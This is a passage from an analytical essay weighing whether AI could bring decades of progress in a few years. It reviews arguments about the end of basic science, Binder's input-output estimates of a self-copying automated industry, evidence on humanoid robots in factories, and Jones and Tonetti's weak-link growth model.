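Wilczek and Carroll support only the claim about fundamental physics, and in a weaker form. They expect physicists to keep finding new particles or laws, but doubt that anyone will build anything with them. Wilczek notes that we still don't know what most of the universe's mass is made of. Carroll says it would be ludicrous to claim that scientists understand the levels above particle physics, such as psychology or economics. Ricón also expects other sciences to continue, and says that a detailed understanding of the human body would enable much better medicine.

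Horgan comes closer to predicting an end to basic research as a whole. He thinks science has already made its greatest discoveries, including evolution, the structure of DNA and the expanding universe, and that each can be discovered only once. But he expects scientists to keep filling in details, such as how a mutation triggers breast cancer. Under the OECD's definition, this work is basic research if it isn't aimed at a particular treatment. Drug companies can do more with such details than with the discovery of DNA's structure, though biologists might find them less exciting.

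AI researchers could still study millions of unexplored materials and biological mechanisms if only fundamental physics ended, but if all basic research ended, they could only recombine what people already understood.

### What known laws leave undiscovered

Philip Anderson, who studied the physics of solids, argued in his 1972 essay *More Is Different* that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't enable anyone to work out from them how larger systems behave. He accepted the first step of the argument for engineering, writing that, except under extreme conditions, these laws are ones "we feel we know pretty well" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2012). *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) records his view that the more particle physicists learned about such laws, the less relevant the laws seemed to the problems of the rest of science.

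Anderson's objection is about scale and complexity. An exact quantum description of n particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a speck of dust has vastly more particles than that. Researchers therefore need approximations, and they usually have to know how the material behaves to find good ones. A memoir, *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025), quotes his conclusion that each level of organisation "can require a whole new conceptual structure".

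Superconductivity, in which some materials lose all electrical resistance when cold, is the classic case. Experimenters came across it in 1911. Physicists had the necessary laws by the late 1920s but needed about thirty more years to explain the effect with them, a delay that *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) also cites. In 1986 experimenters found materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures than the theory led physicists to expect, and physicists still don't agree on an explanation. Hospital scanners depend on superconducting magnets, so this kind of discovery matters to engineers.

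Philosophers have argued about whether Anderson meant a limit in nature or only a limit in what people can work out. According to *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), most who tried to state his position clearly concluded that he had confused the two. The second kind of limit is more hopeful for automated research, since better approximations and more computing power would push it back. AI might have explained superconductivity in far less than thirty years, but it is much less clear that it could have predicted the effect by reasoning alone, before someone cooled mercury and measured it.

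Robbert Dijkgraaf, a string theorist who then directed the Institute for Advanced Study, made a similar argument in *Contemplating the End of Physics* (2020). He wrote that learning the rules of chess doesn't make anyone a grandmaster, and that what physicists know today is a negligible fraction of the physics still to be explored. He expects them to move from studying what exists to studying what could exist. For example, a physicist might write down an unusual law of behaviour, then design a material that obeys it.

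The mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote in a blog post about the essay that Dijkgraaf implicitly agrees with Horgan that fundamental physics has hit a wall. In the comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin observed that working out how to build systems that behave in a certain way under known laws is already called engineering. The mathematician Peter Shor replied to another commenter that physicists often make special materials to understand matter, with no application in mind.

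Maudlin and Shor can both be right, because the OECD classifies research by its purpose. Making a new crystal counts as basic research if the goal is to see what it does, and as engineering if the goal is a better sensor. Either way, the team may see an effect that nobody predicted. It is hard to argue that all basic research could end while engineering carries on, because engineers who build new kinds of things will keep learning new facts about nature, whether or not their work is classified as science.

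### Techniques that nobody understands

If engineers can learn by building, as Watt did with his steam engine, they might not need separate basic research. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, gives a reason to doubt that engineers could keep advancing this way.

In *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System* (2002), Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which describes regularities in nature, and prescriptive knowledge, which consists of instructions for making or doing something. He calls the propositional knowledge behind a technique its epistemic base. At its narrowest, this base is only the knowledge that the technique works. Mokyr argues that techniques with such a narrow base are hard to adapt to new circumstances and stop improving fairly soon, because people can't tell which changes are worth trying.

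Mokyr's evidence comes from economic history. Inventors produced many new techniques between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries, but incomes hardly grew overall. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' summary, his explanation is that the inventions did not lead to a steady stream of refinements and new uses. Mokyr acknowledges that other economists stress falling birth rates and better institutions, so the stagnation alone doesn't show that narrow understanding was the cause. But his mechanism is plausible, because it is hard to fix a machine without knowing how it works.

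Mokyr's argument only slightly weakens the claim that engineering can continue after fundamental physics ends. Engineers already have a broad epistemic base for jet engines and bridges, and discovering a new particle wouldn't broaden it. The argument is a much more serious objection if all basic research ends. Doctors use many drugs whose effects nobody fully understands, and chemists often find catalysts by trial and error. Both fields lack knowledge about particular cells and surfaces that basic research would normally supply.

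Propositional knowledge also covers more than science as universities practise it. Mokyr includes craft knowledge, geography and any other regularity that people can exploit. A company that tests ten thousand alloys and records how each one cracks is adding to propositional knowledge. AI could make such testing much more common, especially with robots to do the physical work.

AI could also produce the kind of technique Mokyr warns about, such as a catalyst that works although nobody can explain why. Mokyr defines a society's knowledge as everything its members know plus what they have stored, and he stresses how hard it can be to access. By that standard, what a model has learned about catalysts helps only if people or other AI systems can extract it and apply it to the next problem. If they can't, they have a technique they barely understand, and progress may depend on searching for more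 techniques like it.

### Horgan's doubts about applied science

Horgan wrote in 1996 that applied science "will continue for a long time to come", though his book is often taken as a prediction that all progress will stop. He expected new materials, faster computers, genetic engineering that makes people healthier, and perhaps even fusion reactors. But he doubted that any of these would force scientists to revise their basic picture of the world.

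A year later, in a talk published by Edge, he was less generous. He saw some validity in the comparison with chess and agreed that applied science had much further to go, but thought its limits were becoming apparent. He gave three examples. After fifty years and billions of dollars, physicists still had no practical fusion reactor. Ageing seemed too fundamental to human biology for researchers to stop. And the United States had spent more than $30 billion on cancer research since 1971, while death rates had stayed roughly flat.

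Horgan gave up on cancer too early. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States has fallen by about a third from its peak in 1991, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because doctors detect cancer earlier and treat it better. His other two examples remain open. Fusion researchers have made progress but still have no commercial reactor, and nobody has stopped ageing.

Fusion and cancer are still a problem for optimists, because they show that an enormous amount of work can remain after the underlying laws are known. Fusion has taken more than seventy years so far. Optimists can answer that AI would do the work faster, but they need to show that the delay came from a shortage of design effort. More thinking would help less if the delay came from a shortage of test reactors or from slow tests of materials.

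In *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science* (2026), Horgan goes further and says that applied science also seems to be "running out of gas". His main evidence is research finding that papers and patents have become less likely to break with earlier work. That research is evidence about the pace of progress under human effort, and it doesn't show that engineers are running out of possible improvements. Horgan also doubts that AI will lead to genuine breakthroughs, because his students lean on it too heavily and scientists use it to churn out poor papers. These are real problems, but they are weak evidence about whether AI can design a better engine.

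### The version that holds up

Engineers could probably improve products for a long time without new fundamental physics, as long as people or AI systems keep studying how particular materials, chemicals and organisms behave. If that research stopped too, progress would last longest in fields where engineers already understand much more than they have put into practice, as in much mechanical design. It would slow sooner in medicine, where researchers often don't know why a treatment fails.

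A new particle that engineers could make and control would overturn this. Muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons, can make hydrogen nuclei fuse without extreme heat. But each muon lives for about two millionths of a second and triggers only a hundred or so fusions, which release less energy than it takes to make the muon. A similar particle that never decayed, for example, could in principle make a new kind of power plant possible.

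Even then, a particle a thousand times as heavy as a proton would have to trigger more than 50,000 fusions just to recover the energy needed to create its mass. It would also have to avoid sticking to the helium that fusion produces, which is one of the limits on muons. Carroll's argument doesn't rule out such a particle, but it suggests that anyone who wanted to use one would probably have to manufacture it at great expense.

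An earlier warning would be a repeatable measurement, at ordinary energies, that disagrees with the Standard Model in a system simple enough to calculate exactly, such as a hydrogen atom. A strange result in a complicated material would be much weaker evidence, because physicists usually can't calculate precisely what the known laws predict for it. The claim would also be in doubt if AI systems with plenty of laboratories couldn't improve a product that was still far from its physical limits until a new fundamental law was discovered.

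## The case that automated industry could grow fast with existing technology

Besides improving its designs, industry could get more out of known physics by copying itself, if machines could do every job involved in making machines. Today it can't, because every new factory needs human workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots and AI systems that replaced them would remove this limit. Owners could then use each year's output to build more mines, power plants, factories and robots, which would produce more the following year, and growth would compound without any new science or invention.

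Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Apart from AGI, he assumes only the production methods that American industry used in 2017.

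### An economy with two goods

An invented economy that makes only machines and energy can illustrate the method. One machine in a factory builds two machines a year, and each new machine takes 15 units of energy to build. One machine in a power plant generates 20 units of energy a year. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

With 100 machines, the best split is 40 in factories and 60 in power plants. The factories then build 80 machines a year, using all 1,200 units of energy the power plants generate. Ten of the 80 replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows by 70. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the economy grows continuously at 70% a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or about one year.

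Growth is much slower if the machines are split badly. With 80 in factories and only 20 in power plants, there is enough energy to build 27 machines a year, and growth drops to 17%. People might also use half of the 70 extra machines to make things for themselves, in which case growth would be 35% and doubling would take two years. If every machine needed an operator and there were only 100 operators, any machines beyond the first 100 would be idle.

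The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate for any number of goods. In Binder's version, the balance for the whole economy is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate. A lists what each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. D covers replacing worn-out equipment, and B covers the buildings and equipment an industry must have in place. In the example, the line for machines is 80 = 10 + 0.7 × 100. When all output goes back into production, only one value of g lets every industry grow at the same rate, and that value is the maximum growth rate.

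### A doubling about every year

Binder takes these numbers from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, and from companion tables of buildings and equipment. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of those industries and adds one for robots and one for data centres. Its growth rates imply the doubling times below, in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

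| Assumption added | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing replace labour at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New buildings and equipment take time to start work | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 | 2.2 |

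Construction delays matter because the economy could have grown in the meantime. The table assumes an average wait of six months before materials for a building are in use, and one month for equipment. The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders don't need all the materials on the first day. If the average waits were two years for building materials and six months for equipment, the economy would still double in about a year and a half with plants running day and night.

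In his essay, Binder says that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. That figure evidently leaves out the delays, because it is twice the doubling time he gets without them. The last row of the table includes the delays and the extra mining equipment, and gives a doubling time of 2.2 years even with plants running day and night.

He also writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but in his own series it lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, with plants running day and night and before any delays. Even then, the economy would grow far faster than it does now, when doubling takes decades.

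Other assumptions may make the estimate too slow. In 2017 companies used machinery to save labour because workers were expensive. The series finds that this shift towards machinery has more than halved the American economy's maximum growth rate since 1947. If robot labour were cheap, a steel mill that used more labour and less machinery might be the better choice again. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months after allowing for older methods, shorter-lived equipment and factories without offices. He calls these adjustments a grab bag of effects, and some rest on rough guesses about how flimsy a machine can be and still work.

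### The robot's price and the last human tasks

To show how cheap machine labour could become, Binder considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the robot would do about $263,000 worth of work, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. This assumes that it works as fast as a person, hardly ever stops, and is made on a production line as large as a carmaker's. It also assumes that the work is still worth $30 an hour, but that value would fall once millions of robots were competing to do it.

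The robot's price also leaves out the cost of its computing. The series estimates that one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. That figure depends on how much computing power is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of this span a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, although he expects those costs to fall quickly.

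Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Out of 100 workers, five would start out doing the tasks that machines can't do, and the other 95 could move to those tasks as production grew. If production doubled every year, growing twentyfold would take a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

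The arithmetic assumes that almost anyone can learn the remaining tasks and is willing to move to where the work is. That is reasonable for packing boxes but not for a job that takes ten years to learn, where the few people who already have the skill would limit output. Growth also depends on the share of tasks that still need people. If people do one task in five, output can grow only fivefold. In the economists Jones and Tonetti's model of such weak links, total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

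### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Binder's calculation starts with industry already fully automated. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought call a rough research note, describes how industry might reach that point and what could follow.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. An AI system could see what each worker is doing through phones or cameras, give advice and reorganise the factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better work by individuals would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would multiply output by twelve, which the two round to about ten.

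This estimate looks too high. Some of the best firms do well because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains partly double-counts them. Binder's series also uses a much smaller gap between plants, in which a plant better than 90% of its competitors gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap. Tenfold output would also take far more steel and electricity than existing mills and power stations can supply, however well AI directs their workers.

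Robots replace the human workers in the next stage, and the relevant measure becomes the time it takes to double the number of robots and other machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour takes roughly half the value, but automated plants could also run at night, and Davidson and Hadshar think this more than makes up for it. They then assume that AI management would speed things up two- to fourfold, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.
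- **From robots.** A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much, worth $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small share of the factory that made it, and fast growth would require many new factories. Allowing for this gives one to two years, and cheaper design and management work brings it back to about one.

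Both estimates depend on adjustments that nobody has measured, and the note's appendix ends with "a few years". The agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory method. Binder's version is more thorough because it includes the mines and power plants that supply the factories.

After that, growth would accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess from learning curves in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubled once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, the doublings would become infinitely fast after six years, so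 something would have to stop the acceleration.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper limit on how fast automated industry could grow. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they think machines might eventually double in days or weeks. This would happen in the last stage they describe, when tiny machines build things with atomic precision. Animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but a fly only has to make another fly, while an industrial economy has to make things as different as furnaces and computer chips.

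### Broad automation instead of research

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade mainly because AI would multiply research effort. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute that emphasis in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is that research contributed little to past growth. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. By official estimates, research by private companies contributed 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett double the figure to include public research, which brings research's share to about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more buildings and equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Employers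 also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating all labour is worth far more than automating research alone.

The one-fifth figure probably understates research's share, because companies bought some of that equipment only after research had made it worth buying. In the standard growth model, an efficiency gain of 0.4 points a year eventually adds about 0.67 points to growth in output per worker, using Erdil and Barnett's weight of 0.6 for labour. That would raise research's share to roughly 35%, still a minority.

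A bigger problem is that the historical share comes from a period when research effort grew by a few percent a year, so we can't infer from it what would happen if effort grew ten-million-fold. Erdil and Barnett answer that any AI able to replace researchers could replace most other workers too. They judged that only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks can be done with abstract reasoning alone, and that the others involve laboratory work, equipment or long projects with other people. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it takes over research.

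The order may differ between fields. AI research could be an early exception, because most of it happens on computers and, Binder writes, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Erdil and Barnett's order is more plausible for medicine or materials, and it would mean that robots and new laboratories arrive before science speeds up greatly. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's view, research could increase greatly while people still do most physical work.

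Erdil and Barnett also differ from Binder. They expect companies to keep finding better methods as they produce more, whereas he holds technology fixed.

### Robots in 2026

Binder's calculation depends on machines that can do all the physical work. He argues that AI able to do every remote job would be able to control a robot, because remote jobs already demand real-time control and spatial reasoning. He doesn't think robot bodies are the obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them too. These cases show that a machine can do skilled work when it is controlled well, but they don't show that it can do most jobs as quickly and cheaply as a person working by hand.

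Ordinary industrial robots are already common. The industry federation counted five million in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. At that rate, the number would double every eight years. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements, and general-purpose robots are far rarer. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* forecasts that Chinese shipments of humanoid robots will rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, writes that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms.

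The humanoid robots working in factories mostly do one simple job each. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot made by Figure positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours. That is one part every 50 seconds, and the robot did nothing else, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. City News Service reports that humanoids in a Chinese bearing workshop take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15.

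These figures imply a payback period much longer than six weeks. BMW's robot ran for the equivalent of about 1,500 hours a year. If an hour of human work is worth $30, a robot working those hours at 40% of human speed, roughly the speed in the bearing workshop, would do $18,000 worth of work a year. Centrum.cz puts the current price of a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, or roughly $100,000 to $230,000. Even the cheapest would take more than five years to pay for itself, not counting electricity and repairs.

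Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. It also reports that the company Aitu expects its garment robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. But a few weeks earlier, 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) quoted Aitu's chief executive as putting the robot's efficiency at only 20% to 30% of a person's. According to Centrum.cz, nobody has yet publicly demonstrated a payback on a factory line.

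Software is improving quickly, which supports Binder's view that control is the main obstacle. In September 2026, Figure reported that its robots completed 56% of trials of chores such as making beds and folding towels in 30 homes they hadn't trained in. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. These are the company's own results, and a 44% failure rate is too high for robots to run a factory alone.

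This doesn't refute a calculation that starts from AGI, but it shows how large an assumption AGI is. Binder says current AI isn't close to AGI and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and physical work could take longer.

### What dollar tables leave out

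Binder measures inputs in dollars, but a factory needs particular materials and machines. Each industry makes many products, and they can't all replace one another. The same amount spent on machinery might buy a simple press or part of a lithography machine for advanced chips, which takes far longer to make. Dollars would work well if each industry's products were interchangeable. If every mill made the same steel, for example, a 2017 dollar's worth would be a fixed weight.

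The equipment data are coarser still, covering only about 70 broad groups. Binder assumes that each detailed industry needs its group's average amount of equipment per dollar of output. Readers of the series suggested that chip-making could therefore be a hidden bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that he hadn't investigated in detail and that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck.

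Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Data from other rich countries also give growth rates similar to the American one. But the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model is unlike any real country. Machinery makes up 17% of its output, compared with about 1% in the United States. The tables describe industries as they run today, so they can't show whether a machinery industry could grow that large without a shortage of some particular input.

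### Start-up shortages and energy

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects that robot factories would need materials, which more robots would have to mine and transport. Von Neumann's method already accounts for this by counting the mines and trucks as part of what the economy has to copy. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year.

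The objection has more force at the start, when hardly any of the robots exist. In the two-good example, an economy with the wrong mix of machines grew at 17% instead of 70%. The real economy also has the wrong mix, with many shops and offices but few machine-tool factories. In the part of the series on the transition, Binder calculates how quickly the United States could change that mix without lowering anyone's living standards. He uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants run day and night, half of output is reinvested and construction adds a half-year delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

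He gets these times by assuming a planner who always makes the best investment. Real investors would have to guess which shortages come next, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked. A simpler model in the series suggests that caution wouldn't delay growth for very long. The whole economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output a year into a self-copying industry, and in about twelve years if they put in just 0.1%.

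Energy also limits growth after the start. Building enough factories and equipment to quadruple the size of the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Solar power avoids both problems but needs a lot of equipment. A later part of the series calculates the limit on growth from the payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by this time. The payback time for today's solar panels is about 1.6 years, which limits growth to about 64% a year.

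Switching from fossil fuels to solar lengthens the doubling time for the whole economy in that calculation from about 7 months to 17. Storage would lengthen it further. An earlier estimate in the series included four hours of batteries, but Binder has agreed with a reader that this isn't enough for a reliable supply. He also describes lightweight panels that would generate as much energy in days as it took to make them, but they go beyond existing technology because they depend on materials that nobody yet produces at scale.

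### Regulation and demand

Governments could try to prohibit this growth. Binder thinks they would slow it but couldn't stop it, because the factories would move to a more permissive state or country, which would soon be much richer. This is a good argument that a ban by one government would fail. It is weaker if a few countries control something that everyone needs, such as the best chips or AI models. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Ordinary permits also take time, but his more detailed calculation of construction delays assumes that AGI eliminates that time.

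Fast growth also requires demand for the output, and one reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output that doubled every year would grow tenfold in a little over three years. Once that demand was met, continued growth would need another motive. Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting so that rivals don't overtake them, which is plausible for weapons but much less so for consumer goods such as washing machines.

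### More output and better products

If output doubled every year for ten years, it would grow about a thousandfold, but the goods would be the same ones American factories made in 2017. People could have many more houses and hospitals, but the hospitals would offer only treatments that doctors already knew how to give. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress would make the economy about 3.5 times as productive. Once it was growing at full speed, an automated economy could increase physical output that much in less than two years without developing new drugs any faster.

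For the same reason, Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP. When machines make everything, manufactured goods become very cheap, so a thousandfold rise in their quantity could raise the value of what people buy by far less than a thousandfold.

Automated industry would still help with research, because it could supply laboratories and equipment in enormous quantities. Fusion engineers, who now struggle to pay for one test reactor, could build a hundred and test a hundred designs at once, though the materials would age no faster.

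## The case that bottlenecks keep the speed-up small

Binder's doubling times apply once machines can do every job. The sceptical view is mostly about the years before then, when machines do some jobs almost for nothing and can't do others at all. Any essential job still left to people is then a weak link that limits overall progress. These sceptics accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but doubt that economic growth or laboratory research will keep pace.

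Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and Bloom's co-author on how new ideas are getting harder to find, uses computing as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert even when the computer can invert it almost instantly.

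American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet arrived. Jones thinks AI might simply be the next invention that keeps growth from slowing. The record shows that a technology can transform daily life without raising the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might eventually do any task, because electricity and the internet could never do that.

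### What free software would be worth

In a talk in May 2026, Jones asked what would happen if people had infinite software. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and he answered that Americans would be about 2% richer. In general, if tasks with a share s of the economy become free, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its former level. For software, that is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling, using shares of time instead of shares of spending.

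The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between tasks, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of one task halves relative to the others, its relative use rises by a factor of 2^σ. At σ = 0.3, relative use rises by only 23%, so the task's share of spending falls. At σ = 1, relative use doubles and the share stays the same.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the version for any σ below 1:

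new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones's 2% figure therefore depends on σ being 0.5, which makes the exponent 1. The table shows new output as a multiple of old output for other values of σ.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
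| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The value of σ hardly matters for software but matters a great deal for larger shares of the economy. At σ = 1, making even one task free would raise output without limit.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between labour and machinery at about 0.3, and two newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because the estimates also include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.3 and 0.7.

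The value chosen for σ, the elasticity of substitution, has already changed at least once. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a gain of 19% if AI replaced half of all inputs. That figure fits σ = 0.2, while σ = 0.3 would give a gain of 35%.

The formula also holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it leaves out anything displaced workers would produce in other jobs. Suppose that a third of the economy is office work, a third is physical work by people, and machines do the rest. With σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of office work raises output by 19%. But if all the office workers also moved to physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%. Binder relies on workers changing jobs in this way when he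 argues that production wouldn't be held back for long if people still had to do one task in twenty.

### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti let workers move in their full model, which they first use to explain American growth since 1950. The model economy is a fixed list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches a task to machines when they cost the same as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task while people hardly improve.

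They divide the growth in efficiency, meaning output from a given amount of labour and equipment, into two parts:

growth in efficiency = improvement on all tasks + machines' share of income × machines' extra improvement

For American business since 1950, growth has been −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year. Nearly all of it came from machines improving faster than people.

If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same pace, at least 87% of the growth in efficiency would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that improving them further made almost no difference, and the tasks left to people would have limited growth. This is the best historical support for weak links, because it suggests that better machines contribute little unless they also spread to new tasks.

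But the result depends on how many tasks firms automated, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over around 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum estimate of machines' extra improvement drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the historical data no longer show that automation drove growth.

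### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and the extra output funds more research. But research involves the same mix of tasks as everything else, so any task that still depends on people slows both discovery and production. In the growth equation for ideas, their choices amount to λ = 1, which means no parallel penalty, and β = 3, which means steep diminishing returns.

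They run the model at two speeds. In the slower case, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. These are the results in the version of March 2026:

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' extra improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
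| Growth in income per person | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher | Infinite, unless people must always do some tasks |

Once income becomes infinite, the model no longer describes a real economy, but its results for the years before that are informative. In the faster case, income per person almost quadruples between 2040 and 2050. At 2% annual growth, that would take nearly 70 years. So a model built around weak links can produce fairly close to a century of progress in a decade, although the decade starts later than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

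In the slower case, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or people will keep 3% of them. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task. If people keep some tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and have already revised them. In their January draft, income in the slower case was 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Estimates for the next ten years vary even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in efficiency. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year.

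### When machines take over the last human tasks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI and that a growth economist would have been familiar with its parts ten years ago. Coey suggests five changes.

**Research aimed at bottlenecks.** In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. In practice, companies would concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. Jones's account supports this, because he says that these weak links earn high returns. But high returns don't guarantee quick success. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race between driverless vehicles, despite the obvious rewards.

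The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems speeding up their own development. This omission matters a great deal if AI takes over research before most other work.

Jones and Tonetti take the values of λ and β from research done by people. AI might make it easier to find and combine earlier results, and returns to research would then diminish more slowly.

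Companies can add AI workers by investing in them, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. But in the model, machines can already replace people at any task they do cheaply enough, so AI workers would help only if they could do the remaining tasks.

In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, which leaves out machines that help people. For example, better equipment might let a nurse care for more patients, easing a weak link without automating it.

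Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a model. Most of them would speed up growth, but nobody can tell from a list by how much.

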